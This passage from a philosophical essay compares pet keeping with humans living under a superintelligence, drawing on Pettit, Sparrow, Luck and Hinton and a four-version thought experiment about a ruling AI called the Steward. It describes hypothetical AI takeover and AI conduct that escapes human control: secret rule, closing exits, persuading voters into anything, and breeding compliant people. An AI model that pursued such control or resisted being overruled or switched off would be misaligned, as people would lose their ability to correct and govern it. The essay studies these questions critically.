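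The rider who leaves the horse's reins slack does nothing, but Tuan noticed that owners use their power all the time, often out of love. Affection can be a reason to interfere with an animal as well as a reason to leave it alone. Joan, for example, has Alfie clipped because she likes him to look smart, and she picks him up when he would rather be on the floor.

Rossi, borrowing from Tuan, defines a pet as an object of affection that we dominate. He thinks this is unjust because the law leaves owners' power largely unchecked. He says the United States enforces no standards for keeping pets apart from its cruelty laws, so the owner decides whether a dog gets enough food, medical care and company. Rossi cites estimates that more than half of American dogs and cats are obese, that between a quarter and a half never see a vet, and that the average owner spends about 40 minutes a day interacting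 with a pet. He admits that the data are poor. But if the figures are even roughly right, kindness is not a reliable safeguard, because many people with overweight dogs presumably adore them.

Like Cochrane, Rossi does not think that keeping pets is wrong in itself. He wants states to adopt a "bill of rights" for pets, with a dedicated agency to enforce it. Pets would be entitled to food, water, shelter, medical care, physical and mental stimulation, and company where it suits them. Some countries already have part of this. Healey and Pepper note that owners in the United Kingdom commit an offence if they fail to take reasonable steps to meet their animals' needs. But Healey and Pepper doubt that such reforms go far enough, because the owner remains in charge.

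### What Swiss law takes from an owner and what it leaves

Swiss law is a good test of that doubt because it aims to protect animals' dignity as well as their welfare. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Animal Welfare Act* (2005), in force since 2008, defines dignity as the animal's "inherent worth", which people must respect when they deal with it. Anyone who puts a strain on an animal without "overriding interests" to justify it disregards its dignity. Strain includes pain, suffering, harm and anxiety, as well as humiliation, major interference with an animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive instrumentalisation, which means treating it too much as a tool. Swiss law thus leaves room to object to the host who dresses his dog as a clown, even if the dog is happily wagging its tail.

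Friedli and Binder (2020), in *The Dignity of Kangal Fish in the Context of the Swiss Animal Protection Act*, describe a seven-step procedure that officials use to weigh the interests. The officials state the aim of the proposed treatment, set out the facts, and ask whether the treatment would achieve the aim and whether something gentler would do instead. Then they give each strain on the animal one to three stars and each human or other interest one to four. Only the severest strain and the weightiest interest count, and the treatment is justified only if the interest has more stars than the strain, so a tie is decided in the animal's favour.

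Kangal fish nibble dead skin, which can relieve itching in people with psoriasis. For this treatment, keepers leave the fish hungry and move them into a bare basin with nowhere to hide. Officials gave the strain on the fish two stars and the patients' relief three, so they allowed the treatment. A bar owner asked to keep the fish in a footbath for his customers. His request failed at the fourth step because there are many ways to entertain people in a bar without fish. The canton refused permission, and a court rejected his appeal.

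Friedli and Binder say it makes little sense to approve or condemn neutering across the board, because the strain depends on the animal's species, sex and age and on the method, and the interests involved differ for a cat, a horse and a piglet. Suppose an owner wants to neuter a tomcat that roams. The operation is a strain because it takes away an ability, but it prevents kittens that might starve and would kill birds if they survived. Animal health and the environment both count as legitimate interests, so the owner has a good case. If the cat instead lives in a flat with no other cats and the owner just dislikes the smell, the case is weaker. Friedli and Binder say such private interests do not count, so the owner would need a better reason, perhaps that the operation would make the cat calmer or healthier.

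Excluding private interests is the most important check on an owner's power, because she can no longer justify a strain on the animal by saying that she wants something. As written, this rule is close to what Pettit asks for. It does not go as far as Healey and Pepper's principle that power over an animal must be justified by that animal's own interests, because the fish went hungry for the sake of human patients and officials may weigh freedom of ownership among the relevant interests. Hehemann, in *The Protection of the Dignity of Laboratory Animals in Switzerland*, argues that dignity also has a core that no interest can override. This core rules out extreme cruelty, denying an animal's essential needs and treating it solely as an instrument.

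The law leaves much of Joan's power unchecked. According to FSVO's *Dignity of the animal*, a page from the Swiss federal veterinary office, the weighing procedure is for people who handle such questions at work, especially when they license animal experiments. The bar owner had to go through it because he needed a permit. Joan would not have to justify herself to an official before deciding when Alfie goes out, whom he meets or whether to sell him, and most of these decisions put no obvious strain on him. Death is not on the list of strains, though a lawyer might argue that it counts as harm. None of the seven steps gives anyone the job of arguing for the animal, and the fish had no right to appeal, as the bar owner did when he lost.

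Some simpler Swiss rules reduce an owner's power more directly. Guinea pigs, rabbits and parakeets must live in pairs or groups, and a cat kept alone must have daily contact with people or be able to see another cat, according to Expatica, a news site for people living abroad. Healey and Pepper note that one of the danger signs Robert Goodin lists is that the weaker party can get something vital from only one source. A guinea pig with a companion does not depend on its owner for all its company, though it still depends on her for food.

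Swiss shelters also typically require anyone who adopts a cat to provide a cat flap. In another comparison, Pettit likens unused power to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. A cat with a flap can come and go freely, but its owner can still lock the flap whenever she likes. If the adoption contract let the shelter take the cat back when she locked it, she could no longer do so at will. The cat would know nothing about the contract, but its freedom to go out would depend less on her mood.

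## Humans as the pets of a superintelligence

Swiss officials can limit what a cat's owner does because they have more power than the owner. If a superintelligence kept humans as pets, there might be nobody powerful enough to limit what it does. Writers and engineers have imagined this situation since the nineteenth century, and some have liked the idea.

### From a letter in 1863 to Wozniak's dog

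In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, using the name Cellarius, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off tame than wild. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He called on readers to destroy every machine immediately, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

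It is unclear how much of this Butler meant. His reason for expecting kindness is weak in any case, because farmers also need hens and still keep many of them in crowded sheds.

The comparison became famous through a warning from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Darrach (1970) interviewed him for *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky was worried about computers that ran a country's economy or defences. He said that switching one off would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that once computers had control, people might never get it back. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky therefore saw life as a pet as the best that people could hope for after something had gone badly wrong.

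Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was more cheerful. When Liversidge (1987) asked him in an interview for Omni magazine whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, he said he easily could, and added that he could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". People often join this quote to his remark that he was rooting for the machines, as TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* did in August 2026, but he made that remark earlier in the interview, when Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, based on a visit in 1989, reports that he doubted machines would take over. When he compared people to dogs, he probably meant that robots would be much cleverer than people, not that they would be in charge.

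When Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, compared future humans to pets, he meant that machines would be in charge. He had once wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on, according to Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak*. By June 2015 he found the prospect of being a pet comforting. He told a technology conference that it would turn out really well for humans, though not for hundreds of years, Fortune (2015) reported. "We want to be the family pet," he said, according to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*. He had started giving his own dog steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others".

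Wozniak takes the welfarist view of his own life. He doesn't mind who runs it if it is good enough. But such a life depends on what the keeper thinks is good for the pet. Wozniak feeds his dog steak because he has decided that this is kind. A vet might disagree, and the dog has no say in whose judgment is followed.

### Why friendliness would not make people free

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, thinks that becoming pets would be a disaster for people even if they lived very well. His target is the "Friendly AI problem", the problem of making sure that a superintelligence will care about human interests. He likes to call it the problem of how to ensure that AI does not eat us. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that solving it would still leave people unfree. He relies on Pettit's theory, in which someone dominates you if they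 can interfere in your choices at will, even if they never do. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. Anyone who can interfere in people's choices at will, and whom they cannot stop, dominates them.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices and would be clever enough to defeat any attempt to stop it.
4. Making it friendly would change what it wanted to do, but not what it could do.
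5. Therefore people would not be free under a friendly superintelligence.
6. Freedom matters so much that people have a strong reason not to create something that would take it from everyone.
7. Therefore people have a strong reason to halt research that might lead to a superintelligence.

Sparrow takes premise 3 from the people he is criticising. They want to ensure that a superintelligence is friendly because they think nobody could control an unfriendly one, so they can hardly reply that people would keep it in check.

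They could reject premise 1 instead. *Digital Domination* (2025), which defends Pettit's idea of freedom as a way of thinking about AI, mentions several philosophers who think that only interference makes people unfree. On their view, a superintelligence that left people alone would leave them free. But people would still have reason to worry, as in the case of Joan and her spaniel Alfie, that the kindness may not last. A spaniel needs its owner to stay kind for about twelve years, while humanity would need this for as long as there were humans. If the chance of a friendly superintelligence turning hostile were only 0.1% a year, the chance of it doing so would be about 8% over an eighty-year life and about 63% over a thousand years.

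Sparrow's argument is most distinctive where that risk is zero, and there he has to answer three objections.

On Pettit's definition, power dominates people only if it is arbitrary, so a superintelligence that always acted in people's interests may not seem to dominate them. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In his view, people can be free under such power only if they could resist it when they thought it was going wrong.

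A superintelligence might ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, much as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can clearly help people achieve their goals. But he thinks a free people needs a government that listens to them and that they can stop if it fails to persuade them, ultimately by overthrowing it. An AI that listened only because it chose to could stop listening at any time.

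*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) strengthens this answer by comparing a superintelligence with a central bank. Politicians leave interest rates to bankers who know more than they do, but they can change the bank's mandate and occasionally do. When officials have too much power, Pettit's followers recommend reforms such as closer oversight, narrower mandates or new officials. None of these helps if the ruler is far more capable than the people meant to oversee it. They might have a legal right to overrule it but be unable to do so in practice.

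Like the frail woman with the mastiff, weaker humans might still control a superintelligence if they had strong enough allies, which would presumably have to be other superintelligences. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels imagine a society in which machines called Minds look after humans extremely well. In *Excession*, one Mind reads people's thoughts without their permission, and the others show their contempt by giving it an obscene nickname. The prospect of disgrace gives the humans in the novel some protection, but they do not control that protection, because it depends on what the other Minds happen to disapprove of.

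One objection is that a superintelligence's makers could ensure that it never wanted to act against people's interests. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of Pettit's theory. He answers that if the AI simply never wants to hurt people, it still could if it wanted to, so people are still in its power. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, or that something with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might be slightly wrong and would then stay wrong.

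Sparrow's doubt about agency is weak. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, as the philosopher Morgan Luck points out in a reply to him, but they are still agents.

The larger problem is that Sparrow concedes too much here. An AI that could not act against people's interests might still throw out their alcohol to protect their health. His own answer about the benevolent dictator implies that people who could not resist this would not be free. To be consistent, he should ask for an AI that cannot overrule people's *wishes* about their own lives.

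Even that might not be enough if the people who built the AI had permanently fixed what counts as a wish. The man who gave a friend the key to his drinks cabinet could get it back by asking. People who permanently fixed a superintelligence's motives could not reverse their decision, and it would also bind their grandchildren, who had no part in it.

### Looking a machine in the eye

Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye. They can pass it despite some inequality, such as one being rich and the other poor, so long as the poor one does not have to bow or flatter to stay safe. If you look at the floor when your landlord comes round, you probably feel dominated, and you probably are, since people are usually good judges of where they stand with others.

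Sparrow thinks humans would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react. He says many women and many employees will recognise what it is like to live around someone who can make trouble for them on a whim.

These would be real harms, and a welfarist could count them too. But they arise because people aren't sure that the AI is friendly. Suppose people had lived with it for three hundred years and it had never hurt anyone. They might talk to it as easily as to a neighbour, and Sparrow would have to say that it dominated them just as much as before. A superintelligence that was good at dealing with people would presumably be good at putting them at ease. The test can reveal domination by a master whom people fear, but not by one they have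 learned to love, so it gives Sparrow little help where he most needs it.

### If the ruler were God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why it matters so much whether Sparrow is right. People board planes even though a crash would kill them, because they expect to arrive safely. But if the best possible outcome of a flight were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, nobody would need to know the odds of a crash before refusing to board. Similarly, if the best that people can hope for from a superintelligence is life as its pets, and such a life is bad, they can refuse to build one without working out the odds of anything worse (provided that the alternatives to building one are not worse still).

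Luck tests Sparrow's reasoning by putting God in place of the AI. The comparison requires only a God who has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as a friendly superintelligence and who could intervene in the world, even if God never does. Each of Sparrow's points then seems to apply. God's goodness, like the dictator's, gives people no control. God might consult them, but they could not overthrow God. A perfectly good God is unable to want anything evil, yet believers still regard God as an agent. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that there is no God. People who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe that God does, have to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

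Luck also points out that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could run the kind of state he recommends. Luck admits that Pettit may have been stressing how hard this is for humans.

Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God. That would upset many believers, but it is not absurd for someone who values freedom to hope that no all-powerful being is watching.

He could also say that people have a reason to trust God that would not apply to an AI. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It* discusses Plato's question of whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. Many believers reject both answers because they think God and goodness are inseparable, so God could not choose badly. Nobody thinks this about an AI, whose goodness would be the work of engineers who might get it wrong. A person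 can reasonably want a perfectly good ruler to exist and still refuse to build something that might turn out to be one.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, make a related objection to Luck. They think the idea of an AI that rightly dominates people is highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they do not. They are surely right about people who do not understand it. Those people could judge the AI only by its past behavior, and a hostile AI waiting for the right time to act might have behaved just as well.

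### Two futures and a parent's power

Luck's own solution is to deny that people should want to be completely free. He describes two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent and fearful, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that has, or may soon have, a superintelligence. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want an AI that never acts against their interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against their interests at all.

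Most readers will share his preference for the second future, but it damages Sparrow's argument less than it seems to. In the first future, humanity dominates everyone it does not kill. Someone who cared only about freedom from domination could therefore prefer the second future too, because far more individuals escape domination in it. The example shows that one group's freedom may have to give way to the freedom and lives of others, but not that people should accept a ruler for their own good, which is what being a pet involves. An AI that stops a massacre acts more like a police officer than like Joan, who decides when Alfie eats.

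Luck also tells the reader that the AI is right, but the people in his second future would know only that a machine had overruled them all on a matter of war and peace. It would look the same to them if the AI had misjudged the danger and the aliens had really been about to attack.

Luck's other example is the family. He reports that the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children. Gheaus thinks that removing every opportunity for parents to misuse their power with impunity would deprive children of something more important, namely good care, including intimacy with the people who bring them up. She concludes that parents should keep some unchecked power, but under the arrangement that leaves children least dominated. Luck takes this to show that domination is sometimes permissible, though he accepts that kindly domination may be acceptable for a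 child and not for an adult.

That caution is wise, because Gheaus's argument depends on small children needing affectionate care, which they can get only from people who have power over them. To extend the argument to adults, there would have to be something they need just as badly and can get only from a ruler they cannot control. A cure for cancer might be important enough, but Gheaus's standard would then require people to look for the least dominating way to get it, such as using a less powerful AI that they could switch off. Parents are also under some control themselves, since a court can take a child away from an abusive parent, but no court would have such power over a superintelligence.

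### Optimal freedom

Luck says people should want "optimal freedom", which is the most freedom they can have under a ruler that would interfere only when interfering was right. Such a ruler would weigh the good it could do against the freedom people would lose. It would stop a mother from burning her son with a cigarette, but not from scolding him a little too harshly, because parents' freedom to raise their children matters more than sparing him a few sharp words.

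On Pettit's theory, this is an enormous reduction in freedom, even though it sounds modest. Luck correctly notes that Pettit thinks people can be more or less free from domination, but how free they are depends on what a ruler is able to do, not on how often it does it. The AI could stop the scolding and chooses not to, like the rider who lets the reins go slack. So Luck's ruler could interfere with people very little and still leave them almost none of the freedom Sparrow defends.

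Luck might answer that the ruler could give up every power except the power to prevent atrocities. But an AI strong enough to stop all of humanity from going to war would presumably also be strong enough to interfere in one family's home life. He would do better to say openly that freedom in Pettit's sense is worth giving up for a ruler who is always right.

Luck's disagreement with Sparrow would be real, but smaller than it first appears. Sparrow makes a good case that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he does not show that this would be worse than anything they might gain in return. He allows that people might in some circumstances have reason to agree to become an AI's pets, though he regards that prospect as a threat and not a promise. One such circumstance might be a plague that only a superintelligence could stop. Luck shows that it can be reasonable to want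 less than complete freedom, but he says he is not particularly confident that an AI would be the right kind of ruler. He could therefore agree with Sparrow that nobody should build a superintelligence, but his reason would be the risk that it ruled badly, whereas Sparrow objects even to one that ruled well.

### Handing over decisions

Recent writers have focused more on how humans might come to be in this position. People might gradually hand over control because the machines make better decisions, without ever losing a struggle with them.

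In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should deliberately hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. The essay calls this handoff very important and recommends AIs that think about moral philosophy and change their values as a result.

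Such an AI would avoid one of the dangers Sparrow mentions, because it could correct a mistaken idea of human interests that an AI with fixed values would keep forever. But its values would also be harder to verify, because tests show what an AI values at the time of testing, and this one might later reason its way to different values. If its new values were better than ours, we might not be able to tell.

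Sparrow's objection would depend mainly on whether people could take back the power to decide. If they could, they would resemble politicians who leave interest rates to a central bank, and his objection would be much weaker. If they could not, their initial agreement would hardly matter, just as a man who sells himself into slavery is still a slave even if he chose his master carefully.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes an AI that spares people the fatigue of making decisions by telling them what to have for dinner, whom to date, which job to do and how to vote. They become "happy slaves" who have given up their autonomy for convenience. If they could take back their decisions whenever they liked, the AI would not dominate them, but while they followed it they would still not be working out for themselves what to aim at. Cochrane thinks Truman Burbank has lost something close to this,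 though Truman has been deceived and these people have not.

Conversely, a superintelligence could have complete power over people but refuse to give them any advice, leaving them to make their own choices about careers and marriage, including bad ones. Their autonomy would be intact, but Sparrow would still call them pets. *The Solved World*, a blog essay, holds that a free person must be able to choose wrongly and must also have some real ability to push back against whoever sets the terms. A kind superintelligence could easily grant the first by leaving people alone. The second would be much harder to grant, because people could push back only for as long as it let them.

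## What carries over from pets to humans and what does not

A post widely shared in 2026 made life as a pet sound even better than Wozniak had. It argued that dogs stumbled on their own superintelligence, humans, about twenty thousand years ago. According to the post, dogs live among wonders they take for granted, and humans, whose thoughts they cannot follow, meet all their needs. It added that there are now about a billion dogs, that most of them are fairly happy, and that hardly any have to work.

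The figure of a billion dogs is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes many street and village dogs that have no owner. The Chinese writer Deng Siyuan quotes the post in *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* (2026), an essay on the news site Huxiu, and asks why people should expect the fate of dogs rather than that of some other animal. The United States had more than 26 million working horses and mules in 1915 and 3 million by 1960. The number fell because horses cost more to run than engines that did the same work, not because people had come to dislike them.

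Deng also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian showed people a photograph of an animal and told some of them that it was about to be slaughtered. Those people rated its intelligence and capacity for pain lower than people who thought it would stay in its pasture. So what keepers think of an animal can depend on what they want it for. A superintelligence might have no guilty conscience to ease, but it might still treat people the way people treat horses.

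Even if people could count on the dog's fate, the post leaves out the wolves. No wolf became a dog; some wolves had descendants that lived near people, and over thousands of years people bred those into an animal that enjoys life as a pet. Anyone alive when a superintelligence took over would be in the wolves' position, and only their distant descendants could be in the position of the dogs.

### A contented country under four arrangements

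Calder is an imaginary country of five million people run by a superintelligence called the Steward. The Steward wants people's lives to go well and is good at making that happen. Hardly anyone in Calder is ill for long or short of money. People choose their own jobs and friends, and 95% of them tell pollsters they are satisfied. But the Steward makes the laws, sets the budget and commands the police.

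Consider four versions of Calder:

1. **No removal.** People can complain, and the Steward listens, but they cannot remove it or stop it.
2. **Exit.** The same is true, except that anyone may move to a neighbouring country that humans run, which has decent farmland and hospitals, and may come back later.
3. **Override.** The Steward governs from day to day, but voters can reverse any decision or switch the Steward off, and the switch works.
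4. **Shaping.** People cannot remove the Steward, and for twenty generations it has decided who has children, favouring those who like being governed. Now 99% are satisfied, and hardly anyone can imagine wanting a vote.

| Version | Abolitionist | Welfarist | Citizenship | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | Wrong, because the Steward can value people's interests at zero, as an owner can. | Permissible if these are the best lives available, which depends on whether self-rule is part of a good life. | Wrong, because people are able to help run their society and the Steward shuts them out. | Wrong, because the Steward can interfere at will, however rarely it does. |
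| Exit | Mostly acceptable, because nobody owns a person who is free to go. | Permissible, and safer, because people whose lives go badly can escape. | Better, but the Steward still owes a share in decisions to those who stay. | Better only if the Steward cannot close the border. |
| Override | Acceptable, because the Steward works for people and does not own them. | Permissible, but worse than no removal if voters choose badly and self-rule adds little to their lives. | Acceptable, because people decide together what their society is for. | Acceptable if voters can tell when to use their power. |
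| Shaping | Wrong, because the Steward has created compliant, dependent people to suit itself. | Permissible if the lives are good, though people's contentment proves little. | Wrong, because the Steward has closed off other ways of life and still withholds membership. | Wrong, just as with no removal, because liking a master does not reduce his power. |

Everyone can accept the override version, though a welfarist might regret it. The exit version is less stable than it looks. If the Steward is much more powerful than the neighbouring country, it can close the border or take that country over, so people can leave only as long as the Steward lets them. The right to leave protects people only if something other than the Steward's good will upholds it.

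The abolitionist's property argument does not easily apply to the no-removal version, because the Steward does not legally own anyone. An absolute monarch could also have his subjects killed, but we do not usually say that he owned them. The domination argument describes what is wrong in Calder better than the property argument does.

Calder is an awkward case for the citizenship view. If the Steward talks to everyone each week, watches what they enjoy and changes the laws to suit them, it treats people roughly as Donaldson and Kymlicka ask people to treat oxen. They can answer that interpreters are for those who cannot take part directly, and that it is wrong to treat someone as dependent where they could manage for themselves. The Steward might reply that people cannot manage by its standards. Whether that is a good reply depends on how people differ from oxen.

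### What people would lose

Joan's spaniel Alfie has never run his own affairs, and neither did his ancestors for thousands of years. The people of Calder governed themselves until the Steward came. This loss strengthens the case against the Steward on every view that values self-rule. Because it happened only recently, the obvious remedy is to give people their government back, rather than the membership that Donaldson and Kymlicka offer oxen, which lost their more independent ways of life thousands of years ago.

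The difference matters less for some people than for others. A woman who lived under a dictator before the Steward arrived has not lost a vote, and she may find the Steward a great improvement. To claim that the Steward wrongs her, she has to argue that she was entitled to self-government all along, and critics of pet keeping have to argue the same for dogs.

A voter in a democracy would lose more under the Steward than her one vote in three million, which almost never changes the result. She could also argue with her neighbours, join a party or stand for office, and a government that ignored enough people would lose power. Under the Steward, all the voters together have no more control than one of them.

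### Knowing who is in charge

The domination argument was weakest where it claimed that unused power is bad for a dog that would never know about it. People in Calder do know about the Steward's power. They can understand that they live by its permission and resent it, as Nora might in *A Doll's House*. Even Kolodny, who thinks a difference in power matters only when it registers with the people involved, could object to the Steward if people deferred to it. A welfarist can object too, because humiliation and worry make life worse.

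If the problem is that people would know they are ruled, the Steward could keep its rule secret. Deng compares this with the Serengeti, where lions seem to live wild lives while rangers decide how many there should be and how far they may roam. People might likewise go on falling in love, writing poems and fighting small wars, unaware that the Steward was managing the climate and deflecting asteroids.

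A secret Steward would spare people the humiliation, but they would be in Truman Burbank's position and unable to object. A hedonist could still prefer it, but anyone who thinks Truman has lost something should prefer a Steward that people know about, even though they would be less happy.

### Refusing what you do not understand

Dogs can only assent, but people can consent, refuse and give reasons, so the Steward does not have to guess from their behaviour whether they accept it. It therefore has to meet a higher standard than a dog's owner does. A dog that pushes its head into the harness has done all it can to agree to a walk, whereas a citizen can cheerfully obey the law without having agreed to it.

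It also means that people could make the Steward's rule legitimate, whereas pets cannot authorise their owners. If the people of Calder debated the question for a year and then voted to appoint the Steward, they would have authorised its rule, at least for a time. But that authorisation would not cover their grandchildren, or people who changed their minds, unless they could later withdraw it, as they can in the override version.

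Pepper and Healey's account of competence looks dangerous when applied to humans. It permits Dan to vaccinate Hubert the cat by force because Hubert cannot understand what a vaccine is for. Suppose the Steward discovers that something in the water will cause a disease in forty years, through a process no human can follow, and wants to inject everyone. It could say that people who refuse understand the injection no better than Hubert understood the vaccine.

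But people, unlike Hubert, can understand that the injection is supposed to prevent a disease, ask how often the Steward has been right before, and decide whether to trust it. Patients do this with surgeons every day, though few could explain the operation. If that is enough to make a patient's refusal final, people remain competent to refuse however intelligent the Steward is. This reply is weaker if the Steward proposes something for which people have no concepts at all, because they would not know what they were refusing.

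Being able to argue also makes people open to persuasion. Joan cannot talk Alfie into wanting a bath, but the Steward might be able to talk people into almost anything. If it could win a vote on any proposal, good or bad, a win would be little evidence that the proposal was good. People would need advice from someone it had not persuaded, and a way to reverse their decision after trying it out.

### Adults, babies and Hinton's mother

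Francione replies to people who compare dogs with children that children grow up. The adults of Calder are already grown, which strengthens the abolitionist and citizenship objections to making them dependent. Luck bases a defence of kindly power on the example of parents, and that defence is weaker here because adults do not need bringing up.

Adults also depend on others, since hardly anyone in a modern city could grow enough food or repair the power grid. But they depend on many people, who in turn depend on others, and they can usually change their doctor or employer. A spaniel cannot change its owner, and in the no-removal version nobody can replace the Steward.

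The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has nevertheless proposed a family relationship as the model. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Evolution has given mothers instincts that make a baby's crying hard to ignore. Hinton wants researchers to build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it keeps caring about people once it is more intelligent than they are. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

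A baby controls its mother only through her feelings. If she stops caring, it can cry all night and get nothing. Alfie has the same sort of control over his owner when he whines at the back door. On Pettit's theory, then, a motherly superintelligence would dominate people as much as an owner would. Hinton could reply that he was looking for a way people could survive, and that a ruler who finds it hard to ignore them is much better than one who finds it easy.

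His model differs from pet keeping in an important way, because a good mother wants her child to stop needing her, while few owners want this from a dog. A Steward that wanted the same for people would treat the no-removal version as temporary and work towards the override version. But the people of Calder were already running their own country when the Steward arrived, so they could fairly ask what they still had to learn.

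### If self-rule is part of a good life

A welfarist who counts only pleasure and pain will find little wrong with the Steward, but someone who thinks that running your own affairs is part of a good life will find much wrong with it. The Steward could run the same hospitals and still let people overrule it, so the lives it gives them do not meet Chappell's condition about the best available life.

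Overruling the Steward may lead to more deaths, though. Suppose voters' mistakes killed 500 more people a year than the Steward's decisions would. In a country of five million, that adds 1 in 10,000 to each person's yearly risk of dying. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* puts American road deaths at more than 350,000 in a decade, which is about the same yearly risk per person. If it is reasonable to accept that risk to get around by car, it is hardly absurd to accept it to govern yourselves. If the mistakes killed 50,000 people a year, or one person in a hundred, many would choose the Steward.

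The Steward might also stage votes on matters it did not care about. If people's welfare depends only on *feeling* in charge, this would work as well as real power without causing any deaths, but it would add nothing if their welfare depends on actually being in charge. The same question arose about cats and control, and for the same reason, no survey of people's moods can settle it.

In *If you’re not supposed to end up as a pet of the AI, …*, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, doubts that an objection to being pets follows from human values. The commenter argues that none of our ancestors was an AI's pet, so we could have evolved to dislike it only by living under much more powerful humans.

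Perhaps evolution did produce this dislike, since resentment of bullies is common. But its origin matters little, as with the tame foxes' liking for company. The commenter's point about our options is stronger. We might learn how to build an AI that cares about people enough to keep them as pets, but not one that cares more than that. Someone who dislikes the prospect of being kept as a pet would then have a reason not to build that AI, unless people needed it to escape something worse.

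### The people who build the keeper

People would design the Steward, or at least the machines that went on to design it, so they can refuse to build it or insist on a working off switch. Wolves had no such choice because they did not design the people who fed them. Sparrow and Luck can therefore warn people before the Steward is built, whereas an argument about dogs cannot prevent a domestication that happened thousands of years ago.

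It also shifts some of the blame away from the Steward. Unlike the woman in Healey and Pepper's story who pushed a child into a pond, the Steward did not create the need for its help. If a company made the country dependent on its machines in order to sell them, the company is more like her. Most people in Calder did not help build the Steward, and a farmer who had never heard of the project did not bring it on herself just because other humans made it.

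In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might apply to humans and says how confident he is in each. He has low confidence that it would favour humans for having made it, because caring for one's parents seems to come from evolution and from human societies in which the old had knowledge to pass on. He has high confidence that it would put its own needs first.

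Van Belle is also confident in a principle he calls "recurprocity", by which a superintelligence might treat weaker beings well in the hope that a stronger successor would treat it well. Wozniak seems to have had something like this in mind when he started giving his dog steak. But Van Belle says his confidence levels are subjective and that no evidence supports the list. Humans have also had the chance to follow this principle, yet few of the many people who now expect a superintelligence have stopped eating chicken because of it.

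In the override version, the people of Calder can switch the Steward off for any reason or none. Francione objects to dog owners having this power over their dogs. If the Steward is sentient, an abolitionist would have to ask whether the people had escaped being property by making the Steward property. They could avoid this problem by building a Steward that feels nothing, but they would need a way to tell whether it feels anything.

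### Whom the shaping would wrong

*Are we the Wolves now?*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, describes how an AI might breed people to be more useful or more predictable, as people bred wolves into golden retrievers. It is hard to say whom the breeding of bulldogs wrongs, but whether breeding people would wrong a particular person depends on when that person was born.

The non-identity problem does not apply to people who are already alive when the Steward takes over. A woman who is forty that day would have existed without the takeover, and she would have kept her vote. If losing her vote is bad for her, the takeover has made her worse off.

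If her grandson's life is worth living, he cannot say, as she can, that the takeover made him worse off. The takeover changed where people lived and whom they met, so without it his parents would probably have had different children or none. This is true even if the Steward never interferes in who has children. After about 120 years, nobody left in Calder could make his grandmother's complaint.

But he can complain about how the Steward treats him now, because it could give him a vote tomorrow and he would still be the same person. So in the no-removal version, the non-identity problem protects the Steward from complaints about having taken power, but not about keeping it.

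After twenty generations of breeding, even this complaint is weaker for a welfarist, because the shaped people do not want a vote and might be miserable if they had to use one. The breeding does not affect the domination argument, which depends on what the Steward can do to them, not on how their lives would otherwise have gone.

The breeding also wrongs the existing people whom the Steward stops from having children. Trut bred from the tamest 10% of her foxes. If the Steward were as strict with five million people, it would bar 4.5 million of them from having children in the first generation. Many of them would badly want children, and their complaint does not depend on comparing anyone's life with never existing.

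Breeding people would also be slow. The first elite foxes appeared in the sixth generation, and six human generations take about 150 years. A ruler that wanted faster results would be more likely to use schools, and the non-identity problem does not apply to schooling. A girl whose teachers train her to love the Steward is the same girl who could have had other teachers, so she can say that they narrowed her life. Her love of the Steward would be an adaptive preference in the ordinary sense. If her descendants were bred to love it, their love would be more like the foxes' liking for people.

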